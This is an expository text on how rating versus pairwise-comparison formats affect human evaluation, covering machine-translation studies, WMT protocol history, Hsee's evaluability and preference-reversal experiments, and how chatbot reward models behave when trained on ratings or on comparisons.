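Agreement between raters was low and almost the same in both formats. Raters agreed with themselves more often on comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest this may be because a second translation gives them more cues. But raters varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). Given the spread in the data, the true difference could plausibly lie between −0.04 and 0.26, so the experiment was too small to establish an advantage for comparisons or rule out a large one.

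### Standardizing scores and filtering raters

To standardize ratings, a researcher subtracts each rater's average from her scores and divides the result by her standard deviation, a measure of how widely her scores spread:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose one rater gives three translations 1, 3 and 5, and a more lenient rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. The first rater's scores have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second's have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1. In the formula rating = a + b × quality, a raises the average as much as it raises each score, so the subtraction removes it. The division removes b. Standardization thus corrects a rater's shift and stretch of the scale, but it can't correct a change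 of weights.

In this experiment, standardization raised agreement only from 0.231 to 0.282, so differences in how raters used the scale explain a small part of the disagreement. The rest must come from random error, different ideas of a good translation, or differences in scale use that a linear adjustment doesn't correct. Comparisons automatically remove a rater's tendency to score everything high or low, but if that tendency was a minor problem here, it makes sense that comparisons gained little by removing it.

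Scores can be standardized by subtracting each rater's average, but comparisons are a list of choices with no average to subtract. Raters can still differ in how readily they answer "no preference", and this answer doesn't show whether both translations were good or both were bad. A Bradley–Terry model could estimate how sharply each rater distinguishes between translations, but fitting it would take many answers per rater, whereas standardizing scores takes only simple arithmetic.

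Kreutzer and colleagues also tried keeping only the raters who were most consistent with themselves. This raised agreement between raters to 0.506 for standardized ratings (8 of 16 raters left) and 0.391 for comparisons (5 of 14 left). When they instead dropped the items on which people disagreed most, keeping at least 70%, agreement rose to 0.324 for ratings and 0.352 for comparisons. Disagreement in ratings therefore seems to come more from particular raters, and disagreement in comparisons partly from particular pairs. Raters said they found it hard to choose between two similar translations, especially two bad ones. When rating, they struggled to weigh different kinds of errors against each other.

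These gains should be discounted somewhat, because dropping the items that people disagree about is bound to raise agreement, and the researchers used a different cut-off for self-consistency in each format. In a later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) write that the common belief that comparisons are easier to judge "turned out to be false" for translation. They cite agreement of 0.51 among the eight most consistent raters for ratings and 0.39 among the five most consistent for comparisons. Among all raters, agreement was 0.28 at best for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, so it would be fairer to say that the reliability results show no clear difference. The students found comparisons slightly easier, scoring them 5.7 on a scale where 10 means very easy, against 4.8 for ratings.

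### Reward models from ratings and from comparisons

The difference between the formats was clearer when they were used to train reward models. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model by regression on the standardized ratings and another with the Bradley–Terry model on the comparisons. They tested both on 1,314 new translations by correlating each reward model's scores with the amount of editing each translation needed to match a human translation. Better translations need less editing, so a good reward model should show a strong negative correlation.

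| Source of the feedback | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All human raters | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Most self-consistent raters | −0.234 | −0.126 |
| Simulated from automatic scores | −0.257 | −0.131 |

Both reward models were weak, but the one trained on ratings was better in every case. The researchers see this as evidence that more reliable feedback makes a better reward model. However, the gap between formats was even larger in their simulation, which involved no human raters and so could not be affected by fatigue or personal scales. A more likely cause is the amount of information in the labels, since the rating task supplied a number for each of 800 translations, while the comparison task supplied only preferences within 400 pairs.

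Christiano and colleagues had found the opposite in their robotics simulations, where the scores varied greatly in size. Kreutzer and colleagues rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1, which makes regression easier. Which format is easier to learn from seems to depend on details like the scale of the scores, which is a separate issue from how much context influences the raters.

The human feedback was also a small part of the training data. The researchers added 90,000 automatically scored translations of other texts to keep the reward models from memorizing a few hundred human judgments, and drew about four in five training batches from the added translations.

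Finally, they trained the translation system against each reward model and measured the results in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The system started at 27.0 and reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Using only the most consistent raters did not improve the results further. With unlimited automatic scores in place of a reward model, the system reached 32.5. A few hundred human judgments in either format thus gave a modest improvement.

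The study has other limits besides its 30 raters. Different people worked in each format, so chance differences between the groups could hide or mimic an effect of the format. The researchers also chose pairs that differed in quality, which should make comparing them easier than choosing between two similar outputs of one system. If this biased the result, it probably favoured comparisons. The alphas aren't strictly comparable either. People giving ratings scored translations of hundreds of different sentences on one scale, while each comparison concerned a single sentence, so the disagreement expected by chance differs.

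### Twenty years of changing protocols at WMT

Translation researchers have been trying out formats for much longer. At WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, research groups submit systems that translate the same texts, and human raters judge the results. The organizers have changed the format of these judgments several times.

| Introduced | Task for the raters |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Score adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5 |
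| 2007 | Rank several translations of the same sentence |
| 2016 | Score one translation from 0 to 100 (direct assessment) |
| 2021 | Mark errors by type and severity (MQM) |
| 2024 | Mark errors by severity, then score from 0 to 100 (ESA) |
| 2026 | Do the same with several translations on one screen |

Adequacy is how much of the meaning a translation preserves, and fluency is how well it reads. Knowles and Lo (2024) recount in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* why the organizers gave up these scales. Raters got few guidelines. Some made up their own rules of thumb, and others used the scales to compare translations. In 2007, raters agreed less on these scores than on rankings, and scoring took a lot of time, so the organizers dropped the scores the following year. This decision supports the claim that comparisons are more dependable, at least when raters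 get little guidance on how to use the scale.

Rankings then remained the official method until 2016. Raters usually ranked five translations, which yields ten pairs (WMT, 2016). But by 2011 the organizers had noticed that a system's result depended on its opponents. A system lost more often if raters frequently compared it with a human translation, and did better if it appeared next to a poor competitor. The other translations should have made the comparison dependable, but which ones a system faced was a matter of luck. A statistical model can allow for the strength of the opponents, and WMT later used one. But as Knowles (2021) points out in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, a ranking also doesn't show how close the best system is to a perfect translation.

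So the organizers went back to ratings, now with a slider from 0 to 100. They ran this method, called direct assessment, alongside the rankings in 2016 and made it the main method a year later. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, reported a high correlation between the two methods' results and estimated that direct assessment would take about 2.5 hours of work per system, compared with 8 hours for rankings. The change was based on these figures, not on agreement between individual raters. Averaging over many judgments had apparently removed most of the noise that had discredited ratings a decade earlier.

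Direct assessment became unreliable when translation systems became very good. According to Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, it wrongly ranked high-quality human translations below machine translations. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, therefore proposed explicit error analysis with MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which an expert marks the type and severity of every error and a formula computes the score. In ESA (Error Span Annotation), a cheaper variant, the rater marks errors and their severity but not their type, then assigns the final score directly. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls the two methods de facto gold standards at WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the 2025 evaluation used ESA for all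 but two language pairs.

MQM and ESA still produce absolute scores, but raters have less room for interpretation because they must first point to specific errors. The repeated changes show that reliability depends on the instructions, the raters' expertise and the difficulty of the material, as well as the number of items on the screen. The organizers often changed several of these together.

### When standardization adds a context effect

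WMT also standardizes direct-assessment scores. Standardization worked in the experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues because all raters judged the same material. WMT has too many translations for every rater to judge them all, so each rater sees a different selection. A rater's average may be low because she is strict or because she saw bad translations. Standardization removes both differences, including the difference in translation quality that the evaluation should measure.

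Knowles illustrates the problem with a translation that scores 50 in three different sessions:

| All scores in the session | Standardized score of the 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

The rater may have given the translation the same score for the same reason each time, but after the correction it is above average beside a terrible translation and below average beside a perfect one. In this example, the context effect comes entirely from the correction.

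This matters most when few systems appear in each session. In 2019, WMT began showing raters passages from one system's translation of a document, so they could judge each sentence in context. A session of about 100 sentences then often couldn't include every system. Knowles recomputed the rankings from 2018 to 2020 without the ratings of human translations, which should not affect the order of the other systems. The order changed in 18 of 25 rankings based on documents, but in only 4 of 21 based on isolated sentences. Many of these changes were swaps between nearly equal systems, but the groups of significantly different systems also changed in 12 of the document-based rankings and one of the others. One system was significantly better than all others in the 2020 Chinese–English ranking, but it lost this clear lead when Knowles artificially lowered the scores of the human translations.

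A remedy is to have all raters score a shared calibration set, then standardize each rater's other scores using their average and spread on that set. The organizers collected such sets in 2022, and Knowles and Lo analysed them. All raters for a language pair had scored the same 100 or so sentences in the same order, but they used the scale very differently. One never gave less than 52, while most others for the same language pair sometimes went below 25.

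Another rater gave every sentence a score between 83 and 87. Several raters placed nearly all their scores at the slider's seven tick marks. In earlier years, when the slider had five tick marks, such raters clustered their scores around those five.

Standardization can align the average and spread of raters' scores, but not the shape of their distributions. If a rater used only a few points of the scale, their standardized scores will still take only a few values. Standardization also can't make raters agree about quality. For the typical pair of raters, the rank correlation between their scores ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech. Knowles and Lo consider selecting raters who agree with each other, but warn that this could remove legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects.

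A calibration set can also make scores comparable across languages. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* describes one with 1,000 machine translations into English, each paired with an English reference.

This 2022 paper acknowledges that comparing two English texts differs from checking a translation against the foreign-language original, but assumes that evaluators apply the same standards in both tasks.

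Knowles and Lo also measured how much neighbouring sentences affect a score. To test raters' attention, WMT had shown them some passages twice, the second time with random words inserted into some sentences. The score of an unchanged sentence fell by an average of 1.9 points out of 100 when it came after a damaged sentence (8,924 cases), and rose by 0.26 points when it came before the first damaged one (2,378 cases).

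The drop is significant but small, and the most common change was zero. Range-frequency theory would instead predict higher scores after terrible sentences. Raters may have become suspicious of the whole passage, or they may have rightly judged that a sentence fits less well into a garbled text. The effect didn't appear for English–Japanese or in the 2021 data.

### Several translations on one screen

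Recent studies combine the two formats by having raters score translations that they see side by side. Song and colleagues compared three tasks for professional translators: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and saying whether one of two translations was better, much better or tied. The same three people judged each translation in all three tasks, which avoids one weakness of the 2018 experiment. The translation systems were also similar in quality, so the choices were harder.

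| Krippendorff's alpha | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Song and colleagues converted all scores into preferences before computing alpha so that the tasks could be compared. Simply choosing the better translation raised agreement by only 0.02 and 0.005, so comparisons had little advantage here either. Marking errors side by side raised agreement more, especially for English–German, but they acknowledge that neither side-by-side task increased agreement significantly among these experts.

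Seeing a second translation more clearly improved consistency. When two translations contained the same error, raters who saw them separately marked it in the same place 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw the translations side by side, they did so 68% and 79% of the time. Consistency also improved for translations that raters had not seen together, to 47% and 64%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the raters had done the separate task in 2023 and the side-by-side tasks in 2024.

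Separate scoring also seems to create differences where there are none. Two translations got equal scores about 7% of the time when raters saw them separately, but 17% (Chinese–English) and 12% (English–German) of the time when they saw them side by side. All three tasks put the systems in the same order in every Chinese–English pair, and the only reversal for English–German was not significant. For a developer who only needs to know which system is better, it may therefore be enough to have raters choose the better translation without marking errors, which cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

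In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested how many translations to show at once. Professional translators marked errors in English–Japanese translations from nine machine systems and one human, and scored each from 0 to 100. They saw one to four translations per screen.

| Translations per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
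| Average difference between two raters | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average difference when a rater repeats a score | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Highest average score of a system | 80.4 | 86.2 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Lowest average score of a system | 58.0 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which reduced rating time by 31% and produced the smallest differences between raters. The evidence that it improves judgments is weaker than the evidence that it saves time. Raters repeated their own scores slightly less accurately with three translations than with one, and much less accurately with two. In a smaller test with other raters, who saw one translation at a time, clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a better-labelled scale reduced the difference between raters from 15.9 points to 13.4, nearly as much as showing three translations together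 did.

The last two rows show a context effect that the researchers don't include among the possible biases they discuss. Every system scored higher when raters saw several translations at once, and the weakest gained more than the strongest. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 22.4 points to between 16.5 and 18.7. This is a scale shift combined with a scale stretch, and it resembles the old finding that an unattractive face gets higher ratings next to an attractive one. A narrower range also leaves less room for raters to differ, so part of the improvement in agreement measured in points may be an artefact that alpha would have corrected for.

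The researchers checked for biases within each screen of translations. A translation's position and its similarity to the others made very little difference. A stronger translation on the same screen had a very small but consistent effect.

WMT has already adopted the method. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced a new contrastive protocol in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, and this year's human annotations come from contrastive ESA (WMT, 2026). The data contain 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems (*In the Blind*, 2026). If the new format raises scores as it did in the English–Japanese experiment, a system that scores 80 in 2026 may be no better than one that scored 75 in 2025.

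## Options judged alone or side by side

In the translation studies, raters mostly put the systems in the same order whether they judged translations alone or side by side. Psychologists have found material for which the order differs. A person who compares items instead of rating them sees two at a time instead of one, and she makes a choice instead of giving a number. Either change can reverse the order, even when people judge carefully.

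### Dictionaries and dinner sets

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and say how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered clearly more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, the average offer was about $24 for the dictionary that looked new and $20 for the torn one.

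Everyone answered in dollars, so the reversal must come from what the students saw, not from the kind of answer they gave. Still, a buyer could reasonably care about a torn cover. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, removed this complication by using two dinner sets in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. A buyer could throw away the broken pieces and still have seven more than in the smaller set.

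| Average price offered | 24 intact pieces | 31 intact pieces and 9 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Side by side | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Hsee named this the less-is-better effect and also found it with ice cream. People who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup, or $1.66 for 8 ounces in a cup that was too big. People who saw both offered $1.56 for the 7 ounces and $1.85 for the 8 ounces.

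In another experiment, students thought a friend more generous for giving them a $45 scarf than a $55 coat. The shop's scarves cost $5 to $50 and its coats $50 to $500. In Parducci's formula, the scarf's position in its range is (45 − 5)/(50 − 5) = 0.89, and the coat's is 0.01. The students seem to have judged each gift by where its price fell within its own category.

Each person saw only one option, so nobody knowingly preferred the worse one. But a reward model trained on separate ratings like these would learn that the smaller dinner set is better.

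### How a second item changes the weights

Hsee's explanation is the evaluability hypothesis. A quality is easy to evaluate if people know enough about its usual values to tell whether a given value is good or bad. Most students know that a torn cover is a defect, but not whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. So when they see only one dictionary, they judge it mainly by its cover. When they see a second, they can compare the number of entries, and they give that number more weight.

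This is a change of weights. Suppose the larger dictionary deserves 8 points for its entries and 3 for its condition, and the smaller one 4 and 9. If entries have weight w and condition has the rest, then:

value = w × entries + (1 − w) × condition

| | Weight of entries | Larger, torn | Smaller, like new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.2 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Side by side | 0.7 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The order reverses when the weight given to the number of entries passes 0.6. People rating one dictionary alone would score the smaller one four points higher, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of people who see both would choose the larger one. The format causes the change in weights here, so a developer who pools the two kinds of judgment is combining answers to different questions.

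The weights are shorthand for how strongly people respond to differences in each quality. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) measured this directly by asking 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score.

| What the students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
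|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

A 300-point difference in exam scores changed the rating by only 0.71 when students had no reference, but by 5.26 when they knew the range of scores. Students who knew only the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. Knowing the range therefore made ratings more sensitive to this one quality. When an item has several qualities, doing this for one of them changes how much each counts toward the overall rating.

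A reference can therefore come from something other than a second item, such as the usual range of values. Hsee tested this in the 1996 paper with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All 202 students learned that lower distortion meant better sound, and half also learned that distortion in most players fell between 0.002% and 0.012%.

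| Average price offered | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range unknown, side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Range known, alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range known, side by side | $222 | $186 |

One sentence about the range removed the reversal, so better instructions can give ratings some of the benefit of showing a second item. Instructions work best for qualities that are measured in numbers. The usual range of tactfulness would be harder to describe in a sentence, though a few examples might convey it.

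In the 1996 paper's four experiments, the shift in preference between viewing conditions was significant whenever the hypothesis predicted one. A full reversal also requires a preference in each direction, and in every experiment one of those two preferences missed the usual 5% threshold. With the dictionaries, for example, the preference for the newer-looking one had a p-value of 0.1. The dinner sets and ice cream gave stronger evidence because both preferences were significant.

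In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023), Vonasch, Hung and colleagues repeated three of the 1998 experiments and called the result "mostly successful". *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about the replication, reports the size of the less-is-better effect among the 403 participants as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

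| | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dinner sets | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The other half of the finding, that people value the better option more when they see both, got weaker support. People who saw both dinner sets did not value the larger one significantly more, and the original difference was small, at $2.33. The evidence that people misjudge such options when they see only one is therefore stronger than the evidence that comparing them corrects the error.

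Seeing two options together can also change how attractive both are without reversing their order. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc in which products that people already considered better than average became less attractive when shown side by side, while low-quality products became more attractive. This may be related to why weak translation systems scored higher when raters saw several translations on one screen.

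### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The kind of answer people are asked for also matters. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safe bets with long shots. One safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot paired with it offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

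In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Two more experiments used buying prices and real money.

| Experiment | Choices of the safe bet that prices contradicted | Choices of the long shot that prices contradicted |
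|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets (173 people) | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets (66 people) | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets (14 people) | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness can't easily explain why the contradictions went mostly one way. In the first experiment, people also reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted them. In the real-money experiment, participants saw every pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later reported similar reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

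They suggested that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward. Apparently they don't adjust it enough, since selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. People who choose have no such starting point. Tversky described a more general "compatibility" principle, which holds that a quality gains weight when it matches the scale of the answer. Winnings and prices are both in dollars, so winnings count for more when people set a price than when they choose.

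However, people in these experiments saw two bets when choosing but only one at a time when pricing, so the number of bets in view could also explain the reversal. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments that separated the task from the number of bets in view. In both tasks, people favoured the riskier bets when they judged bets separately and the safer ones when they judged them together. This suggests that at least part of the classic reversal comes from how many bets people see at once.

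A different experiment kept both options in view throughout. It comes from the work of Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, and concerns two candidates for an engineering job:

| | Technical score | Human relations score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 86 | 76 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 91 |

Most people chose A. Others saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the candidates equally good, and their answers typically implied that B was better. If people add up weighted scores, A's 8-point lead in technical skill outweighs B's 15-point lead only when technical skill gets more than 15/23, or about 65%, of the weight. Most choices therefore implied a weight above 65%, while the filled-in numbers typically implied a lower one.

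Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explain this by prominence: people who choose tend to pick the option that is better on the most important quality, but people who work out a matching value weigh the qualities more evenly. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that choices favoured the most important quality more than matching or monetary values did, and that ratings fell in between. So a person's ratings can disagree with her choice even if she sees both items together.

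Hsee and colleagues point out that prominence does not explain the reversal for the CD players. Telling people the usual range of distortion removed the reversal, but it shouldn't change how important they think sound quality is. Evaluability does not explain the result for the job candidates, because everyone could compare the candidates. The two accounts explain the effects of different changes, and an ordinary switch from ratings to comparisons makes both.

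### Which judgment to trust

The dinner sets are an easy case, since the larger one contains everything in the smaller one and more. Comparisons also help when a difference matters whether or not people have a feel for it. In a 1992 study that Hsee and colleagues discuss, separate groups offered about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds ($80, $78 and $88). Other researchers found that people responded much more to the size of a good when they valued several sizes of it.

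Some differences matter only if a person notices them. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who compares two loudspeakers in a store and buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home, with nothing to compare it to, he can't hear the advantage, but he sees the ugly speaker every day.

Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options often overestimate how much a difference in degree will affect someone who experiences only one of them. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate their happiness from 1 to 9. Some students considered all four sales figures below, and others considered only one.

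| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, all four in view | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Happiness, one in view | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Students who saw only one sales figure cared a lot about whether anyone had bought the book, but hardly at all about how many people had. Those who saw all four figures expected large differences between 80, 160 and 240 copies and underestimated the difference between 0 and 80.

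All of these students were imagining their feelings, so Hsee and Zhang also tested real experiences. One experiment, with 243 students at a Chinese university, had two options: writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of the students who chose between them, 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate, whether they were choosing for themselves or for someone else. Other students were given one option without knowing about the other, and rated their experience from −4 to +4. The average rating was −0.71 for the failure with the larger chocolate and 2.41 for the success with the smaller one.

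The choosers had apparently mispredicted which option would make them happier, rather than deliberately sacrificing happiness. In an extra group of 33 students, 66% expected the failure with the larger chocolate to make other people happier.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the distinction-bias experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021). The poem result replicated, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed. Distinction bias is therefore less well supported than the less-is-better effect.

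Hsee advises deciding what the judgment is for. He considers comparisons better for finding the objectively more valuable option, and separate judgments often better for predicting how people will experience an option they encounter alone. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, warns that the experiments don't establish whether either kind of judgment is reliable.

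Chatbot users usually read one answer at a time, so raters who compare answers may reward a slight difference in polish that no user would notice. But a wrong dose of medicine in an answer can harm a user because she doesn't notice it, and a second answer with a different dose might alert the rater to the error. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger for hidden errors than for small differences in style.

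Whether people judge options alone or side by side matters less when they already know the scale. Hsee and Zhang repeated the poem experiment with a professor's grades, from A to D, in place of sales. Students knew what each grade meant, and they gave almost identical answers whether they saw one grade or all four.

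## Chatbot answers both rated and compared

Hsee chose his dinner sets and ice cream cups to make ratings and comparisons disagree, so his results don't show how often the two formats disagree about ordinary chatbot answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) measured this in *Peering Through Preferences* by collecting both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, judged about 42,000 pairs of these answers in both formats, and people judged 500 pairs.

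Thirteen people rated answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item. The researchers then converted each pair of ratings into an implied preference. If one answer got a 5 and the other a 4, they counted it as a preference for the first, and they counted two 5s as a tie.

The implied preferences differed from the comparisons in 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round, but its table of results has them in this order.)

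### Ties and true reversals

Bansal and colleagues counted the formats as agreeing only if both showed a preference for the same answer or both showed a tie. A tie in one format and a preference in the other therefore counted as a full disagreement, just like opposite preferences.

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
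| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from ties. Ratings and comparisons favored different answers in about one pair in seven for people and one in eleven for GPT-3.5. But among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

The number of ties depends a lot on how researchers set up each task. People's ratings tied in 41% of pairs and their comparisons in 31%. The comparison form asked people to use the "equal" option sparingly, but nothing discouraged them from giving two answers the same score. About 80% of answers scored above 4, so most of them shared three points of the scale. The difference in tie rates alone means the two formats disagreed on at least 10% of pairs.

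GPT-3.5's ties arose differently. Its instructions for comparisons offered only two choices, and the researchers asked it about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. They recorded a tie if it chose a different answer the second time. This happened in 47% of pairs, so many of its ties are an effect of the answers' order.

### How much disagreement noise would produce

If verdicts in the two formats were unrelated, but each format kept its share of ties, people's verdicts would differ between formats in 67% of pairs and GPT-3.5's in 62%. The observed rates are only a little lower. Agreement corrected for chance, as in Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5. The formats seem to agree somewhat better when only outright contradictions are counted. These occurred in 14.2% of people's pairs, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

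The format doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because people also disagree when they use the same one. Using a more lenient rule, which gives half a point when only one of two verdicts is a tie, Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement among the people making comparisons. The same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. So people who used different formats seem to have disagreed about as much as people who both made comparisons.

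The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers combined the judgments of three people per format before comparing the formats, and three people's combined judgment should be steadier than one person's. The 63.1% could therefore mask some effect of the format. To isolate that effect, they would have needed to compare the combined judgments of two separate groups of three who both made comparisons, and they report no such test.

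Still, a modest amount of noise can explain the contradictions. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and each format independently identifies it 78% of the time. Both formats are then right in 61% of pairs and both wrong in 5%, so they contradict each other in the remaining 34%. This matches the figure for people, even though the calculation assumes no difference between the formats.

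The two formats also contradicted each other more often when the answers had similar ratings. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when both formats favoured the same answer and 1.28 points when they favoured different ones. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people choosing between two close answers give more weight to particular qualities, such as accuracy over coherence. This may be right, but random errors would also reverse close pairs more often.

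Noise is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3.5, since the same model did both tasks at a setting that removes most random variation. The model's sensitivity to order explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all. A small test with the stronger GPT-4 found 50% disagreement.

Bansal and colleagues tried a third task, in which annotators saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different preference from the separate ratings. The researchers think that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two answers, as the evaluability hypothesis would predict. But they again don't report how often a second round of separate ratings would have differed from the first.

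### Which qualities people rewarded

According to the paper's abstract, people gave denser answers higher ratings but preferred accuracy in comparisons. The example the researchers discuss at greatest length shows the opposite. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and mentioned PersonX and PersonY once each. One answer was a short question without a blank. The other, a brief story about two people and an orange, broke almost every rule.

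Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the story, and one of them called the short question "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the answers separately gave the short question 4, 4 and 5 points and the story 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the story broke the rules. In another example, all three people who compared two summaries chose the one with more detail, but two of the people who rated that summary on its own complained that it copied the source or didn't summarize it.

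These examples suggest that people who see one answer check it against the instruction, while people who see two look for differences between them. This would be a change in the weight people give to different qualities, and it could matter for a developer who wants a chatbot to follow instructions. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers asked for explanations on only 50 instructions and published a few examples without counting how often each quality came up. People also did not favour longer answers in general, since the answers they preferred and those they rejected in comparisons both averaged 49.5 words.

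### Training in one format and testing in the other

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the pick beat DaVinci-003's answer, with ties counting as half.

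When people compared the answers, a randomly picked Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated the answers separately, training on comparisons no longer had an advantage. It raised the win rate by 4.3 points, while training on ratings raised it by 5.0. The researchers also ran several variants with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

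| Lead of training on comparisons over training on ratings, in points | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, different reward model | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| Same, with ratings converted into pairs for training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, chatbot retrained on the picks | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, the chatbot did better when the test had the same format as the training data. The training method can't explain this pattern, because it also appears in the third row, where both reward models learned from pairs.

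The pattern is consistent, but most of the differences are small. With 553 instructions, chance can move a win rate by up to about four points in either direction. The second and third rows also share a reward model trained on comparisons. Among people, the evidence that matching formats helps comes almost entirely from the test with comparisons, since a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

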